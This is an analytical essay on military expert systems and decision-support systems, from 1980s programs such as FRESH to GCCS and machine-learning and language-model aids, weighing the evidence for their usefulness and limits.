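Albano and Gearhart counted the knowledge engineer among the components of an expert system. This person watches a specialist solve problems, notes which factors seem to influence the result, and turns the reasoning into rules. A specialist could instead learn to program, or a programmer could learn the specialist's field, but Sherwood considered both very difficult and thought knowledge engineering was the most popular and effective method.

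He describes the work in phases. The engineer first learns the specialist's vocabulary and agrees with the specialist on which problems the system should solve. Together they map out the main concepts and the connections between them. The engineer then chooses how to represent these in a program, and the two test a prototype against the answers they would expect from a human. The phases repeat because a failed test often exposes a mistake in an earlier phase.

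Specialists are bad at explaining how they reach conclusions. An artillery officer might say that a wood just looks like a gun position, and it could take an afternoon of going through photographs with him to find out that he looks for wheel tracks. Specialists may also differ in skill and contradict each other, and Albano and Gearhart found no standard method for reconciling them. No one could reliably estimate how long the interviews would take. Developers came to regard this stage as the main bottleneck.

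Because of these difficulties, developers set conditions for a suitable task. David Walden, the president of the research company BBN Laboratories, published a checklist in 1987 that Albano and Gearhart reproduce. Under it, a suitable problem is narrowly defined, human experts have mastered it and agree on how to solve it, and a cooperative expert is available. A narrow problem could still be complicated. Andrew Basden, whom they also cite, gave rough size limits. With fewer than about 10 rules, a person could manage without help, and with more than about 10,000, the system took too long to build and search. The approach also worked best where the rules changed slowly, because each change in the field could mean another round of interviews.

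### Military systems of the 1980s

The Marine thesis applied these conditions to fire support coordination, the work of matching guns, ships and aircraft to targets without endangering friendly troops. The Marine Corps had cancelled an earlier automation project, the Marine Integrated Fire and Support System. Albano and Gearhart expected tired and frightened Marines to fall behind in a modern battle, and proposed an expert system that would recommend how to attack each target. People would supply the inputs and make the final decisions.

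They judged the task suitable because it had acknowledged experts, including the Marines who wrote the field manuals, and because detailed flow charts already set out the procedure. Some of the knowledge was clearly finite, such as the list of munitions and their ranges. They conceded that terrain, weather and the enemy's intentions were harder to model, but thought that a good enough model was possible and that the results would at least equal those of manual work.

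They built no program and ran no trial, so their claim to have proved the idea feasible is too strong. The flow charts show that Marines could describe the steps of coordination, but not that anyone could write rules for the judgement needed within a step. The conditions about agreed expertise and a bounded field are hardest to meet when judging the enemy's intentions. The best-grounded part of the proposal is its requirement for a computer that a single Marine could carry along with a normal combat load, because units seldom took their existing computers on tactical exercises due to their size and weight.

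The Navy went further with the Force Requirements Expert System, or FRESH, at the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii. FRESH was part of Strategic Computing, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that funded military applications of artificial intelligence. Development began in 1985 and cost about $10 million. The system was meant to monitor the fleet's readiness, find replacements for ships that could not sail, work out the consequences of a change, and draw up five-year employment schedules.

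Texas Instruments supplied the knowledge engineer, and officers on the fleet's staff supplied the expertise. The developers installed a small working version before the whole design was finished, then added or corrected parts every 45 to 90 days. Sherwood, a Navy supply officer, examined the system in 1988 to see what would have to change before the Atlantic Fleet could use it. He found that it was still a prototype with very limited operational use.

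FRESH's main daily product was a list of ships that were only marginally ready for combat or not ready at all. The system compiled it by comparing each ship's reported readiness with thresholds that the staff could adjust. The list didn't give the cause, which might be a major equipment failure or just a missed training course, so the staff had to query the system again to find out. The fleet was working on adding the cause to the list.

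FRESH's long-range schedules were worse. They required quarterly schedules as input, which the staff might have spent weeks or months preparing by hand. FRESH then planned each battle group around its largest ship, such as an aircraft carrier, and that ship's maintenance. But destroyers need maintenance at different times from carriers, so Sherwood had little confidence in the smaller ships' schedules beyond the first year.

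FRESH worked best for "what if" questions. If a cruiser could not sail with its battle group, an officer could use FRESH to look for a comparable ship, see how the change would affect the group's readiness, and try other substitutions without altering the real data. Sherwood observed that daily updates took minutes instead of several hours, as did decisions after equipment failures.

Sherwood provides useful evidence of speed but much less about the quality of the decisions. He mentions preliminary results in which FRESH performed about as well as the staff, but he did not set out to test its effectiveness. Its developers later reported that the system had been deployed for two years and had demonstrated gains in accuracy and timeliness. They attributed its acceptance to having developed and evaluated it inside the headquarters that would use it. Given Sherwood's findings, those two years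 seem to include a period when the system was unfinished and the staff did not rely on it much.

Developers also worked on expert systems for supply and maintenance. RAND, an American research organisation, published a guide to choosing development tools together with descriptions of logistics expert systems. *Artificial Intelligence Technology Assessment for the U.S. Army Depot System Command* (Pennock, 1991) still concentrated on knowledge-based systems, on the grounds that they had succeeded commercially more often than any other AI technique. Commercial success is only indirect evidence that such systems would work in a military depot, and weaker evidence that they would work in a headquarters under attack.

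### Brittleness and upkeep

Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail, often without warning, on cases that its designers or its data did not cover. The four rules for the river can fail because of small differences. A battery 4.8 km behind the front does not meet rule 1, whose lower limit is 5 km, although any artillery officer would ignore the difference. If the enemy hides single guns in a row of barns, neither rule 1 nor rule 2 applies. If a civilian haulage firm parks its lorries neatly in the area that rule 1 covers, the rule applies and the firm may end up on the target list.

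Human specialists also make mistakes, but they usually notice when a case is odd. Albano and Gearhart warned that expert systems had no common sense, so people would have to separate sensible advice from absurd. They added that experts don't know everything either, so their rules can't cover every case. The system's safety therefore depends on the user. A lieutenant who needs the program because he can't recognise a gun position is also the least likely to notice when it has mistaken lorries for guns.

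Bad data can do as much harm as a missing rule. FRESH's record of the equipment on each ship came from the first ship of its class, on the assumption that the rest were identical. The Navy's parts centre believed that, five years after construction of a new class began, later ships had at most half their equipment in common with the first. FRESH could therefore apply a sound rule about replacements and still recommend a ship that lacked the equipment for the job. The database also contained duplicates and blanks, and when an answer was wrong, the developers had trouble telling whether the program or the data was at fault. Sherwood thought this nearly doubled the time needed to find a solution.

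Upkeep takes a lot of work, partly because rules depend on each other. If the enemy brings up guns with a range of 25 km, someone has to change the range used in rule 3. The new guns can also be placed further back, so the 15 km limit in rule 1 is now wrong too, but nothing in rule 3 shows this. When the user entered the correct answer, some systems of the period could list the rules that might have caused the error. A person then changed one and ran the case again. Fixing one case can still break others that used to come out right, so each change requires retesting.

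Albano and Gearhart report a dispute over whether expert systems should be able to write their own rules. Supporters thought that fast-changing warfare required it, and opponents feared the consequences of a faulty rule that no person had checked. No system of the time could do it reliably, so people had to maintain the systems, and Sherwood noted that military staff changed jobs so often that projects suffered. Even moving a system from one American fleet to another took work, because the Atlantic Fleet ran its scheduling differently and wanted different inputs and outputs.

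### How structured the tasks were

Writers of the 1980s described expert systems as tools for unstructured problems, which is nearly the opposite of the usual pairing with routine, structured tasks. Sherwood, following the computer scientist Mark Stefik, says that they help users solve "substantial, unstructured problems" that require expertise. Basden lists "well structured numerical problems" among the poor candidates for expert systems, because these problems need none of the systems' advantages. By that standard, an expert system is a bad choice for the logistics officer's fuel calculation, which takes one line of arithmetic.

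MYCIN also did specialist rather than clerical work, diagnosing blood infections. By the account Sherwood cites, it performed at least as well as most of the human medical experts in a comparison. Albano and Gearhart wanted to relieve Marines of "routine, repetitive functions", but they described fire support coordination as extremely complex and looked to field manual writers for the necessary knowledge.

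These tasks are routine only in that they recur. Physicians see many infections and a fleet staff replaces many ships, and through this repetition specialists develop rules of thumb worth recording. The tasks also had some structure from the outset. The physician and the patient agree on the goal, and the possible infections and relevant test results are many but finite. Before the knowledge engineer arrived, there was no written procedure for identifying the infection from the test results.

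Albano and Gearhart described the engineer's job as to "give structure" to the expert's reasoning. In Simon's older vocabulary, the engineer turned a nonprogrammed decision into a programmed one. The task can accurately be called structured after a project succeeds, but a headquarters choosing software needs to know beforehand whether the task suits an expert system. The developers' conditions are more useful for this. The brigade commander's decision to attack does not meet them because experienced commanders would disagree about it, but identifying a gun position might.

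FRESH doesn't fit the pairing well either. It was worst at drawing up schedules, the most repetitive part of its work. It was most useful when an officer thought of the question, tried several answers and chose between them.

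## How decision-support systems work and what they give a commander

Decision-support systems are meant to make it easy to ask "what if" questions, the kind that FRESH handled best. Ginzberg and Stohr (1982), in *Decision Support Systems*, define them as computer-based systems that support decisions where it is impossible or undesirable for a machine to carry out the whole process. Full automation is undesirable for many decisions in a headquarters, since a commander who will answer for the result may want to keep a decision that a program could make.

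### Data, models and dialogue

A decision-support system has three main parts. The data part stores and retrieves facts. The model part holds the calculations, runs them on the data and keeps the results. The dialogue part turns the user's request into retrievals and calculations, and displays the answer as a table, map or graph. Ginzberg and Stohr also describe smaller components, such as a program that imports records from the organisation's everyday systems, which may store them in a different form. They knew of no system that had every component.

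In an invented example, a force has to land 12,000 vehicles and containers through a single port, and a planner wants to know how long this will take if the port works at half capacity.

The planner starts in the dialogue part by selecting the port and changing its capacity from 100% to 50%. The program should make this change in a copy of the data so that other users don't mistake the hypothetical damage for real damage. The data part then supplies the figures: ships bring 400 loads a day, the undamaged port can unload 600, and the road inland can carry 450. The model part calculates the time needed from the rate of the slowest stage. With an undamaged port, the ships are the slowest stage, so landing 12,000 loads takes 12,000 ÷ 400 = 30 days. At half capacity, the port unloads only 300 loads a day, so the landing takes 40 days.

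Halving the port's capacity therefore adds only a third to the time, because the port had capacity to spare. The planner might next ask what happens if engineers restore the port to two-thirds of its capacity. It could then unload 400 loads a day, and the landing would take 30 days again. Further repair would save no time unless more ships arrived. A good display would show the queue offshore as well as the 40-day total. With the port at half capacity, the queue grows by 100 loads a day, so on day 30 there are 3,000 loads still aboard ships that the enemy can attack.

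Each part can also mislead the planner. The port's capacity may come from a survey made before the war. The model treats a tank and a container alike and assumes the ships arrive at even intervals. If the dialogue has no way to add a landing beach, the planner may not think of using one.

Even a simple count can be uncertain. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), British radar stations in the Second World War often disagreed about how many aircraft were in a formation. One rule for the officers who combined the reports was to take the higher number, so if one station reported one aircraft and another reported three, they recorded three. This was a cautious rule for air defence, but a map that showed only the higher number would hide the disagreement from the commander.

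Ginzberg and Stohr found that many decision makers used decision-support systems through an intermediary. Those who used one themselves often ran a few functions, studied the results for hours or days, and then returned to the system. Ginzberg and Stohr also thought that top managers more often ratified decisions than made them, because their staffs had already worked through the alternatives and recommended one. A military staff prepares courses of action in much the same way, so the commander may see only the answers to questions that a planner thought to ask.

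### Effectiveness and efficiency

The best-known account of what decision-support systems should do is a 1978 book by Peter Keen and Michael Scott Morton. Scott Morton had helped devise the grid of structured and unstructured decisions. Johnson summarises their account as three claims: the systems help with semi-structured tasks, which a procedure can only partly settle; they support the decision maker's judgement without replacing it; and they improve the effectiveness of decisions more than their efficiency.

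A fully structured task needs no support for judgement. At the other extreme, Ginzberg and Stohr point out that a program has nothing to provide if nobody can say which data or calculations would be relevant. The decision about the port lies between these extremes, since a model can estimate the landing time but can't determine whether the commander should land there.

The second claim is right about who makes the choice, but a system can still influence that choice. A display that shows landing times but not information about the local population will draw attention to landing times. Cardenas quotes a warning that such systems could make a strategic leader less aware of important information. Johnson thought a decision aid might also make commanders' decisions more uniform, which could prevent some bad ones but could also give the enemy a pattern to exploit.

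Johnson uses "efficiency" to mean performing a given task as well as possible by an existing criterion, and "effectiveness" to mean working out what the task should be and checking that the criterion is relevant.

The difference between efficiency and effectiveness could matter at the port. Suppose that containers are quicker to unload than tanks. A staff that measures its work in loads per day will unload the containers first and report good progress while the armoured brigade waits offshore. If the enemy counter-attacks on day 8, the force ashore may have very few tanks. A program that speeds up unloading improves efficiency, but one that shows which units would be ready to fight on each day might lead the commander to change the order of unloading, which would improve effectiveness even if the daily total fell. Johnson similarly warns that, across a whole campaign, efficient command and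 control could produce many small operations with little strategic result.

Efficiency and effectiveness are harder to separate when time is short. Johnson describes a Soviet rule for judging whether an operation can succeed:

time to carry out the operation + time for control < critical time

The critical time is the point after which the operation can no longer achieve its goal. Time for control covers passing reports up to headquarters, deciding, and passing orders down. Suppose reserves need 10 hours to reach a gap in the line, and the enemy will be through it in 16. That leaves less than 6 hours for control. If the reports and the orders take 2 hours each, headquarters has less than 2 hours to decide, and even an excellent plan will fail if it takes 3 hours to make. In a case like this, doing the same calculation faster can determine whether the operation succeeds. Soviet automation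 concentrated on the deciding stage, partly to give subordinate units more time to plan.

### Fighter Command's graphs

Johnson's main historical example of decision support is the British cabinet meeting of 15 May 1940, where Dowding showed Churchill graphs of Fighter Command's expected decline. By Johnson's definition, a decision-support system "may be computer based" but need not be, so pencil-and-paper work by a research section qualifies. It would not qualify under Ginzberg and Stohr's definition, although it had the same components: records of losses and replacements, a model that projected them, and a display that a busy politician could understand.

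The projection with doubled losses might have been alarming because doubling losses while replacements stay the same more than halves the time a force lasts. As an invented example, a force of 36 squadrons that loses 1.5 a day and receives replacements for 0.5 shrinks by one squadron a day and lasts 36 days. If losses double to 3 a day, it shrinks by 2.5 a day and lasts just over 14 days.

Johnson's reported loss rate of about three squadrons every two days is plausible. In his official report on the battle, *Battle of Britain Despatch*, Dowding (1946) put the losses between 8 and 18 May at 250 Hurricanes. Elsewhere he counted 32 aircraft as two squadrons. On that basis, the RAF lost nearly 16 squadrons' worth of Hurricanes in 11 days, or about 2.8 every two days. The comparison is rough because his total includes several days after the meeting.

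The claim that the graphs decided the matter is much weaker. In his introduction to a reprint of the despatch, the historian Sebastian Cox doesn't mention them, and he argues that Sir Cyril Newall, the head of the RAF, deserves equal or greater credit for the refusal. The cabinet minutes show that Newall did most of the talking, and Cox doubts that Dowding could have prevailed if Newall had opposed him.

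The refusal also lasted only a day. On 16 May, with Dowding absent, the War Cabinet decided to send the equivalent of four more squadrons, and possibly two after that. Newall had the plan changed so that squadrons flew to France by day and returned to English bases in the evening. Dowding was evidently still worried on the 16th. In *Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding's "No more fighters to France" letter* (Dowding, 1940), he asked the Air Ministry to set a minimum number of squadrons for home defence and to send no more fighters to France once the force was down to that number.

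Johnson treats the return of the squadrons from France as a result of the meeting, but it may have resulted from a later decision. According to Aviation Classics' *The letter that changed the course of history*, a popular account, Churchill telegraphed from France for more squadrons and cancelled the order three days later, and all but three of the Hurricane squadrons then came home.

The graphs probably existed. The Air Ministry history confirms that Harold Larnder, whose name Johnson spells "Lardner", led the research section at Fighter Command and that Williams was one of its early members. But Johnson relies on Larnder's *The Origin of Operational Research* (1984), written 44 years after the events. The graphs may have helped Dowding make his case, but there is little reason to think they settled it.

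Williams's graphs also addressed only part of the decision. They projected Fighter Command's losses but did not show what ten more squadrons might achieve, which Newall had to judge as the government's chief air adviser. The main question was whether France could still be saved. Cox argues that if extra squadrons could have stopped the German breakthrough at Sedan, sending them would have been the best choice for Britain too, partly because it would have kept the Germans out of French airfields.

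### The Global Command and Control System

By the 1990s the American armed forces had far more data than Dowding's researchers, and their problem was finding the data that mattered. In 1996 they replaced the World Wide Military Command and Control System with the Global Command and Control System, or GCCS. It was meant mainly to help the president and the secretary of defense direct the forces, and it also served the commanders of joint forces, which combine several services.

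Cardenas describes GCCS as a "system of systems". One subsystem retrieved intelligence, another reported units' readiness and training, and a third plotted positions. A fourth allowed staffs in different places to write a plan together. For deployment, planners used one subsystem to edit the list of forces to be moved and another, the Joint Flow and Analysis System for Transportation (JFAST), to analyse how those forces would flow. A headquarters could follow friendly and enemy units across its whole area on a shared picture.

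Cardenas thought this picture would not be enough for a strategic commander. More information does not automatically lead to a quicker decision, and he observed that leaders preferred to wait as long as possible for the last piece. Waiting used up their staffs' planning time, which could cause a mission to fail. He wanted GCCS to include a decision aid that would help a commander see when to decide.

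He distinguished three levels of support. The simplest retrieves facts and filters them to fit the commander's request. The next does calculations, comparisons and projections, and the most advanced provides models and simulations. His aid would also warn the commander when sources conflicted, display the best or worst case, point out a promising option the staff had overlooked, and test courses of action in a wargame. One proposed function, much like Williams's graphs, would take rates of loss and consumption from simulations, correct them with results from actual combat, and project the condition of the force over time.

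GCCS already had some of this, including planning tools and a transport model, and Cardenas himself says that its applications provided decision support. He found that it lacked a tool organised around the commander's own pending decisions rather than the staff's separate fields. He argues for such a tool by comparing the system's functions with what he and other officers thought commanders needed. He doesn't report watching commanders use GCCS or testing whether his proposed aid would change their decisions. Some of the proposed functions are much harder to automate than others. A program can easily flag two reports that give different positions for the same tank battalion, but it would need a good deal of the staff's own skill to recognise a promising plan that everyone has missed. Builders of later systems, including the American Maven Smart System, have tried to add machine learning to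 a shared picture of this kind.

### Evidence that decision support helps

By 1990 Johnson had found about 192 military decision-support systems, for tasks ranging from assigning aircraft missions to assessing enemy forces. He wrote that no study had examined whether such systems were effective in a military environment. Sherwood's preliminary results for FRESH, from two years earlier, compared the program with the staff, so they did not measure how well it supported the staff's decisions. That would require comparing a staff that has the program with one that doesn't.

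Johnson had to rely on a business experiment, which Ramesh Sharda, Steve Barr and James McDonnell published in 1988 with a review of earlier work. Teams played a business simulation game for eight weeks, some with a decision-support system and some without. Johnson reports that the teams with the system made significantly more effective decisions, examined more alternatives and were more confident in their choices. At first they took longer to decide because they were still learning to use the system, but after about three weeks the two groups took a similar amount of time.

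The length of the experiment is one of its strengths, because a test that lasted an afternoon would have found mainly that the system slowed people down. The result also supports Keen and Scott Morton's third claim, since the teams with the system made better decisions in the end without becoming faster than the others. The three weeks matter for a headquarters because a staff that first opens a new program when the fighting starts may still be slow with it when the important decisions come.

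It is harder to say how far the main result applies to war. A business game has fixed rules and a score, so researchers can tell which team did better. A commander's result depends heavily on the enemy and on luck, and no one can replay the campaign without the computer for comparison. The teams' greater confidence would help a commander who had good reason for it, but one with a bad plan would be better off doubting it.

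Johnson went further and wrote that nobody could ever prove that a decision-support system improves decisions. This is too strong, because he then cites an experiment that found an improvement. Researchers could run a similar test with officers in a wargame, giving the system to some staffs at random and having judges score the plans without knowing which staffs had used it. The results would be better evidence than a list of expected benefits, though they would not prove that the system wins wars.

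Ginzberg and Stohr noted that around 1980, writers began to define decision-support systems by their components, pattern of use or method of development, and paid less attention to whether the systems supported decisions. They thought the likely reason was that the quality of a decision is difficult to measure, but they did not think this difficulty justified the neglect.

### Ackoff's objection

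Russell Ackoff, an American operations researcher, raised a more basic objection in 1979. According to Johnson, Ackoff argued that most of these systems look for an optimal solution, which becomes less optimal as the situation changes. In war the situation changes constantly. Ackoff preferred systems that could learn and adapt quickly.

Johnson called the argument "logical, but irrelevant". In his view, Ackoff had misunderstood what decision-support systems are for. They rely on the user's judgement at every stage, from formulating the problem to choosing the data and the method. A commander who sees that the situation has changed can change the question and run the model again.

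This reply works for the planner at the port, who can enter a new capacity as soon as a crane breaks, but it works less well for the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which Johnson recommends. PERT represents an operation as a network of tasks and shows which delays would hold up the whole operation. In a Soviet example he describes, one group of forces needs a day to assemble and has two days to spare, so a planner can start it up to two days late. If the enemy bombs the roads to the assembly area, the delay may use up those two days. The staff will find out only if someone enters the new travel times and has time to study the result. Johnson also lists the optimal use of resources among the benefits of decision support, so he can't dismiss a criticism of optimisation as irrelevant.

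Later work on military decisions has partly supported Ackoff. In *Implications of Modern Decision Science for Military Decision-Support Systems*, a RAND review for the U.S. Air Force, Davis, Kulick and Egner (2005) concluded that modern decision science rejects the older overemphasis on optimisation, particularly where uncertainty is deep. One alternative is to look for a plan that works tolerably well in several possible situations.

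The half-working port shows how the two approaches can differ. Engineers could repair it to handle 400 loads a day, which would complete the landing in 30 days. Or they could leave it at 300 and open a beach that handles another 60, which would take about 33 days. A program that assumes no further attacks will recommend the repair. But if the enemy hits the port again before unloading starts and cuts its capacity to 200 loads a day, the landing will take 60 days through the port alone and about 46 with the beach.

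Choosing the beach lengthens the landing by 3 days if there is no attack and shortens it by 14 if there is one. On average, the beach is faster if the chance of an attack exceeds about one in five. The staff may have no reliable estimate of that chance, but a commander who is sure it exceeds one in five can choose the beach without a more precise estimate.

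## Whether the two kinds of system can be kept apart

People who distinguish expert systems from decision-support systems usually do so by the kind of problem each is for. In the encyclopedia entry *Decision support system*, Sage reserves decision support for issues that are ill-structured, semi-structured or unstructured. He calls an issue structured when a person knows its elements and how they relate, generally from long experience. He thinks people need little help with such familiar tasks and considers expert systems "very appropriate" for them.

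This position makes more sense if a veteran supplies the knowledge and a novice uses it, because someone who needs little help with a task hardly needs an expert system for it. However, Sage's definition is unclear about whose experience counts.

Smith (1987), in *Merging Decision Support and Expert System Technologies*, a thesis from the University of Cape Town, agrees instead with the 1980s writers who assigned unstructured problems to expert systems. His definition refers to tasks that normally have no algorithmic solution, that is, no fixed sequence of steps to the answer. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, because a gun position can be familiar to a specialist, as Sage requires, even though nobody has an algorithm for recognising one.

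Some fully structured problems need a different kind of help. If a division has 20 engineer companies and 20 broken bridges, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to send one company to each bridge. Once the staff have estimated each company's chance of repairing each bridge and the commander has decided how much each bridge matters, a standard optimisation program can find the best assignment almost at once. The program uses no specialist's rules of thumb, and no officer could match it through experience alone.

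Phillip Abraham of the U.S. Office of Naval Research argued in his foreword to the Collaborative Agent Design Research Center's *A Decision-Making Tools Workshop* (1999) that people can choose among a few options without much effort, but that a complex situation produces more options than anyone can explore without tools. By that reasoning, the problem of the 20 bridges calls for decision support even though it is structured.

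### Four points of comparison

The usual descriptions of the two kinds of system also differ on four points that don't depend on the type of problem:

| | Expert system | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The program reaches a conclusion, which a person may have to approve | The person, after exploring the alternatives |
| **Whose knowledge** | Specialists' knowledge, recorded beforehand | The user's own, together with data and models |
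| **Width of the field** | Narrow, such as blood infections | Often wider, as far as the data and models reach |
| **An unforeseen case** | No rule applies, or the wrong one does | The user can change the question, but the model may lack the part that matters |

The IEEE overview *Decision And Expert Systems* treats the question of who decides as critical. But many expert systems only advise. MYCIN recommended antibiotics, and a physician could disregard the recommendation. Albano and Gearhart's proposed fire-support program would also have left the final decisions to people. Judged by who decides, both programs count as decision support.

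The two kinds of system overlap because "expert system" describes how a program reaches its conclusions, while "decision-support system" describes what a person does with them. A program can therefore be both, like MYCIN, or neither, like a formula that orders fuel automatically. It can also be only one. The port model that estimates landing times supports a decision without using a specialist's if-then rules. A rule-based program that shut down a ship's overheating engine by itself would be an expert system but would not support anyone's decision.

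The second and third points are matters of degree. Someone who knew ports had to decide that the slowest stage would set the pace of the landing, so the port model also contains a specialist's knowledge. The model covers one kind of question about one kind of place, arguably a narrower field than MYCIN's.

The fourth point matters most for safety, and here the person's part in the work makes a difference. A planner who is trying out different port capacities may realise that the model has no landing beach, while an officer who receives only a target list has less reason to think about what the rules omit. Developers can narrow this gap. Whitley, in *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains*, built an expert system shell that showed users the program's reasoning, partly through non-linear documents, so that they could examine the boundaries of its knowledge. This gives users a chance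 to notice that a case lies outside those boundaries, but only if they check.

### Systems that combine the two

By the mid-1980s, researchers were already trying to combine decision-support systems with expert systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Management Science Practitioner* likens the debate over the boundary between them to debates in the late 1970s about how decision support differed from operations research, the use of mathematics to improve operations. By the early 1980s, decision support had become a mainstream part of operations research.

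*Integrating Expert Systems and Decision Support Systems* (Turban and Watkins, 1986) suggested that integrating the two might improve the quality and efficiency of both. *Expert systems and expert support systems* (Luconi, Malone and Scott Morton, 1985) proposed a hybrid, the expert support system, in which a program uses the techniques of an expert system but a person supplies part of the knowledge and helps to direct the work. It was meant for problems so open that developers can write down only part of what a solution requires.

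The port shows what such a hybrid might do. Suppose that the half-working port can unload 300 loads a day until engineers repair a crane, and 400 afterwards. A small expert system, built from the rules of an experienced port engineer, estimates that the repair will take 10 days. The port model then calculates the time needed to land all 12,000 loads:

- in the first 10 days, the port unloads 10 × 300 = 3,000 loads;
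- the other 9,000 take 9,000 ÷ 400 = 22.5 days, for a total of 32.5.

The planner doubts the estimate and enters 20 days instead. The total rises only to 35 days, so doubling the repair time delays the landing by two and a half days. Unless those days are critical, the planner needn't spend time questioning the engineer's rules. Here the planner can vary the expert system's conclusion, whereas a program that printed only "32.5 days" would not show how much the total depended on the crane.

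Smith expected expert systems to merge with decision-support systems rather than replace them and the decision makers who used them. He compared two ways of merging them. Developers could add expert features to the existing data, models and dialogue, or they could build a new environment with extra parts, such as a training system and a component for managing scenarios. He preferred the second but wanted it to start from decision support, because people in that field had learned from their successes and failures in helping managers.

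He put his designs to a panel of academics and practitioners, who thought that a comprehensive toolkit and the scenario component were most likely to improve on traditional systems. The technology for the full design did not yet exist, so he could not build and test it, and the panel could only give an informed opinion about what would help.

Working hybrids came later. *Knowledge-Based Systems and the Decision Sciences* describes three ways of joining expert systems to mathematical models and reports a growing number of working examples of each. An expert system can help with the steps of a decision that the mathematics does not cover, help a user build and choose models, or contain rigorous methods for handling uncertainty, which would avoid some of the trouble with MYCIN's certainty factors.

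*MEDESS* gives a rare figure for the benefit of a hybrid. At KEMA, the shared laboratories of the Dutch electricity companies, an expert support system helped two consultants do twice as much work, and do it more accurately. The result covers only two users and was reported by the project itself, so it shows only that a hybrid can be useful in one office. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from combining the two technologies.

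The proposals had widened again by 1993, when Watkins and O'Leary's *Integration of Intelligent Technologies* looked back on the framework Watkins had devised with Turban and discussed integrating artificial intelligence with conventional information systems of any kind. IEEE likewise describes an expert system as a possible reasoning core for a broader decision-support system. A headquarters that buys such a product needs to know which outputs come from rules and whether its staff can change them, but it doesn't need to classify the whole product as one kind of system or the other.

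### How the person and the program share the work

David Woods, a researcher at Westinghouse, thought designers were concentrating on the wrong thing. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), he described a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, the program requests data and offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The program may also display a justification if the user wants one. The designers judge the program by how often its solutions are correct.

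Woods objected that this arrangement uses the person as an interface between the program and the world. The person collects facts for the program and then has to filter out its bad answers, having taken little part in the reasoning. He quoted a complaint about circuit-design software that did the whole layout itself but left five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to connect them didn't know why the program had placed anything where it did, and had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

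The user is also responsible for the result but has little practical authority over it. If wrongly overriding the program would have serious consequences, one user may always accept its answer, while another may find reasons to reject every answer. Woods called this a double bind. He contrasted it with calling in a human specialist, who generally takes over the authority and the responsibility. A commander cannot hand over responsibility this way, and stays accountable whoever gives the advice.

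Woods left it to readers to judge how typical his imaginary consultant was. He took his evidence about good advice from studies by Alty and Coombs of people who consulted computer specialists at a university. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the specialist controlled the conversation, asked for certain facts, thought for a while and announced a solution. This usually solved a problem, but often not the person's real one. In the better meetings, the two shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a consultant should work like a member of staff, with the human problem solver in charge.

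The same knowledge base can support either arrangement. In the river example, the program applies four rules to reports and produces a target list for the officer to approve. Developers could instead have the officer draw up the list and the program criticise it using the same rules. The program might flag that the list omits a wood containing ammunition trucks and includes a site that the brigade's guns can't reach. It would still be an expert system, because its rules and inference engine would be unchanged, but the officer would do much more of the thinking.

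A second opinion of this kind is most useful when it is based on different evidence from the first. Woods warned that having a person and a program solve the same problem separately and compare answers creates a redundant system rather than a diverse one. If both rely on the spacing of the vehicles, both can mistake the same row of dummies for real ones.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system was designed for technicians who would mainly gather data. In practice, they needed substantial knowledge and had to participate actively, because they met situations the program could not handle, received instructions that left out necessary details, and had to recover from errors.

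This study is better evidence than the imaginary consultant, because people were using a real program on real faults. It counts against designing for a passive user. It did not compare an expert system with a decision-support system on the same faults, so it can't show that one kind is better than the other. It also raises a problem with giving expert systems to novices, who have less knowledge to contribute when the program gets stuck. *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992) drew a similar contrast between classical expert systems such as MYCIN and cooperative ones, in which the person takes a much more active part. It also held that a better interface would not be enough, because a system that communicates well but knows little is of limited use.

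Woods also recommended treating a program's output as evidence for the person to weigh. The value of that evidence depends on how readily the program raises an alert. In an invented example, 10 of 100 wooded areas contain artillery batteries. A program flags 9 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 empty areas, so half of its 18 alerts are correct.

The developers lower the threshold for an alert because they are worried about the battery the program missed. The program now flags practically all 10 batteries but also 45 of the empty woods, so only 10 of its 55 alerts (18%) are correct. It is no worse at distinguishing batteries from empty woods, but an alert is now much weaker evidence of a battery. The absence of an alert is stronger evidence that the woods are empty, since the program misses almost no batteries. An officer who doesn't know where the developers set the threshold can't judge how much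 to rely on an alert or its absence.

### Where learned systems fall

Developers of older decision-support systems and expert systems wrote the model or rules themselves. In machine learning, developers train a program on examples, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs fit them. An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is a decision-support system whose analyses or recommendations come from such programs.

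An image classifier, which assigns pictures to categories such as "tank" or "lorry", resembles an expert system in that it performs a narrow task that specialists can do but find hard to explain. But it doesn't meet the definition in *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), which requires expert-level performance from explicit representations of knowledge, because nobody has written down the criteria the classifier uses.

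Training a classifier means the knowledge engineer no longer has to interview the artillery officer, although someone still has to label the photographs. The classifier may recognise guns whose spacing is slightly too uneven for rule 1. But if it mistakes a haulage yard for a battery, the officer can't trace the error to a faulty rule. The developers may have to collect more pictures of haulage yards, retrain the classifier and check that it still recognises guns.

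The same kind of classifier can mark possible tanks on an analyst's screen or steer a missile, so the type of program doesn't determine who decides either. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm can reportedly capture fixed targets in an emergency without an operator's intervention. Its developers trained the algorithm on more than 800,000 frames, equivalent to a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames a second, and the paper questions whether this is enough for a weapon. The comparison with film probably understates the training, because carefully chosen still pictures vary more than successive frames of a film. The number of different vehicles, places and weather conditions would be more informative than the number of frames or hours.

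A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in response to a request, is harder to classify. The user asks the questions, as with a decision-support system, and can ask about almost anything. But it may give a finished recommendation, as an expert system does, without a list of rules or a stated model behind it. A planner who asks how long the landing will take may get the correct answer, 40 days, and a clear explanation. The planner can check the explanation, but unlike a list of applied rules, it is not a record of the steps that produced the answer.

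Much depends on how developers connect the language model to other programs. If it passes the planner's question to the port model and returns the result, it serves as the dialogue part of a decision-support system, and the planner can inspect the calculation. If it produces the figure by itself, the planner has to check the figure another way. A language model that can also send orders to the docks does more than support decisions. The three arrangements could look the same to the planner, who types a question and reads a reply.

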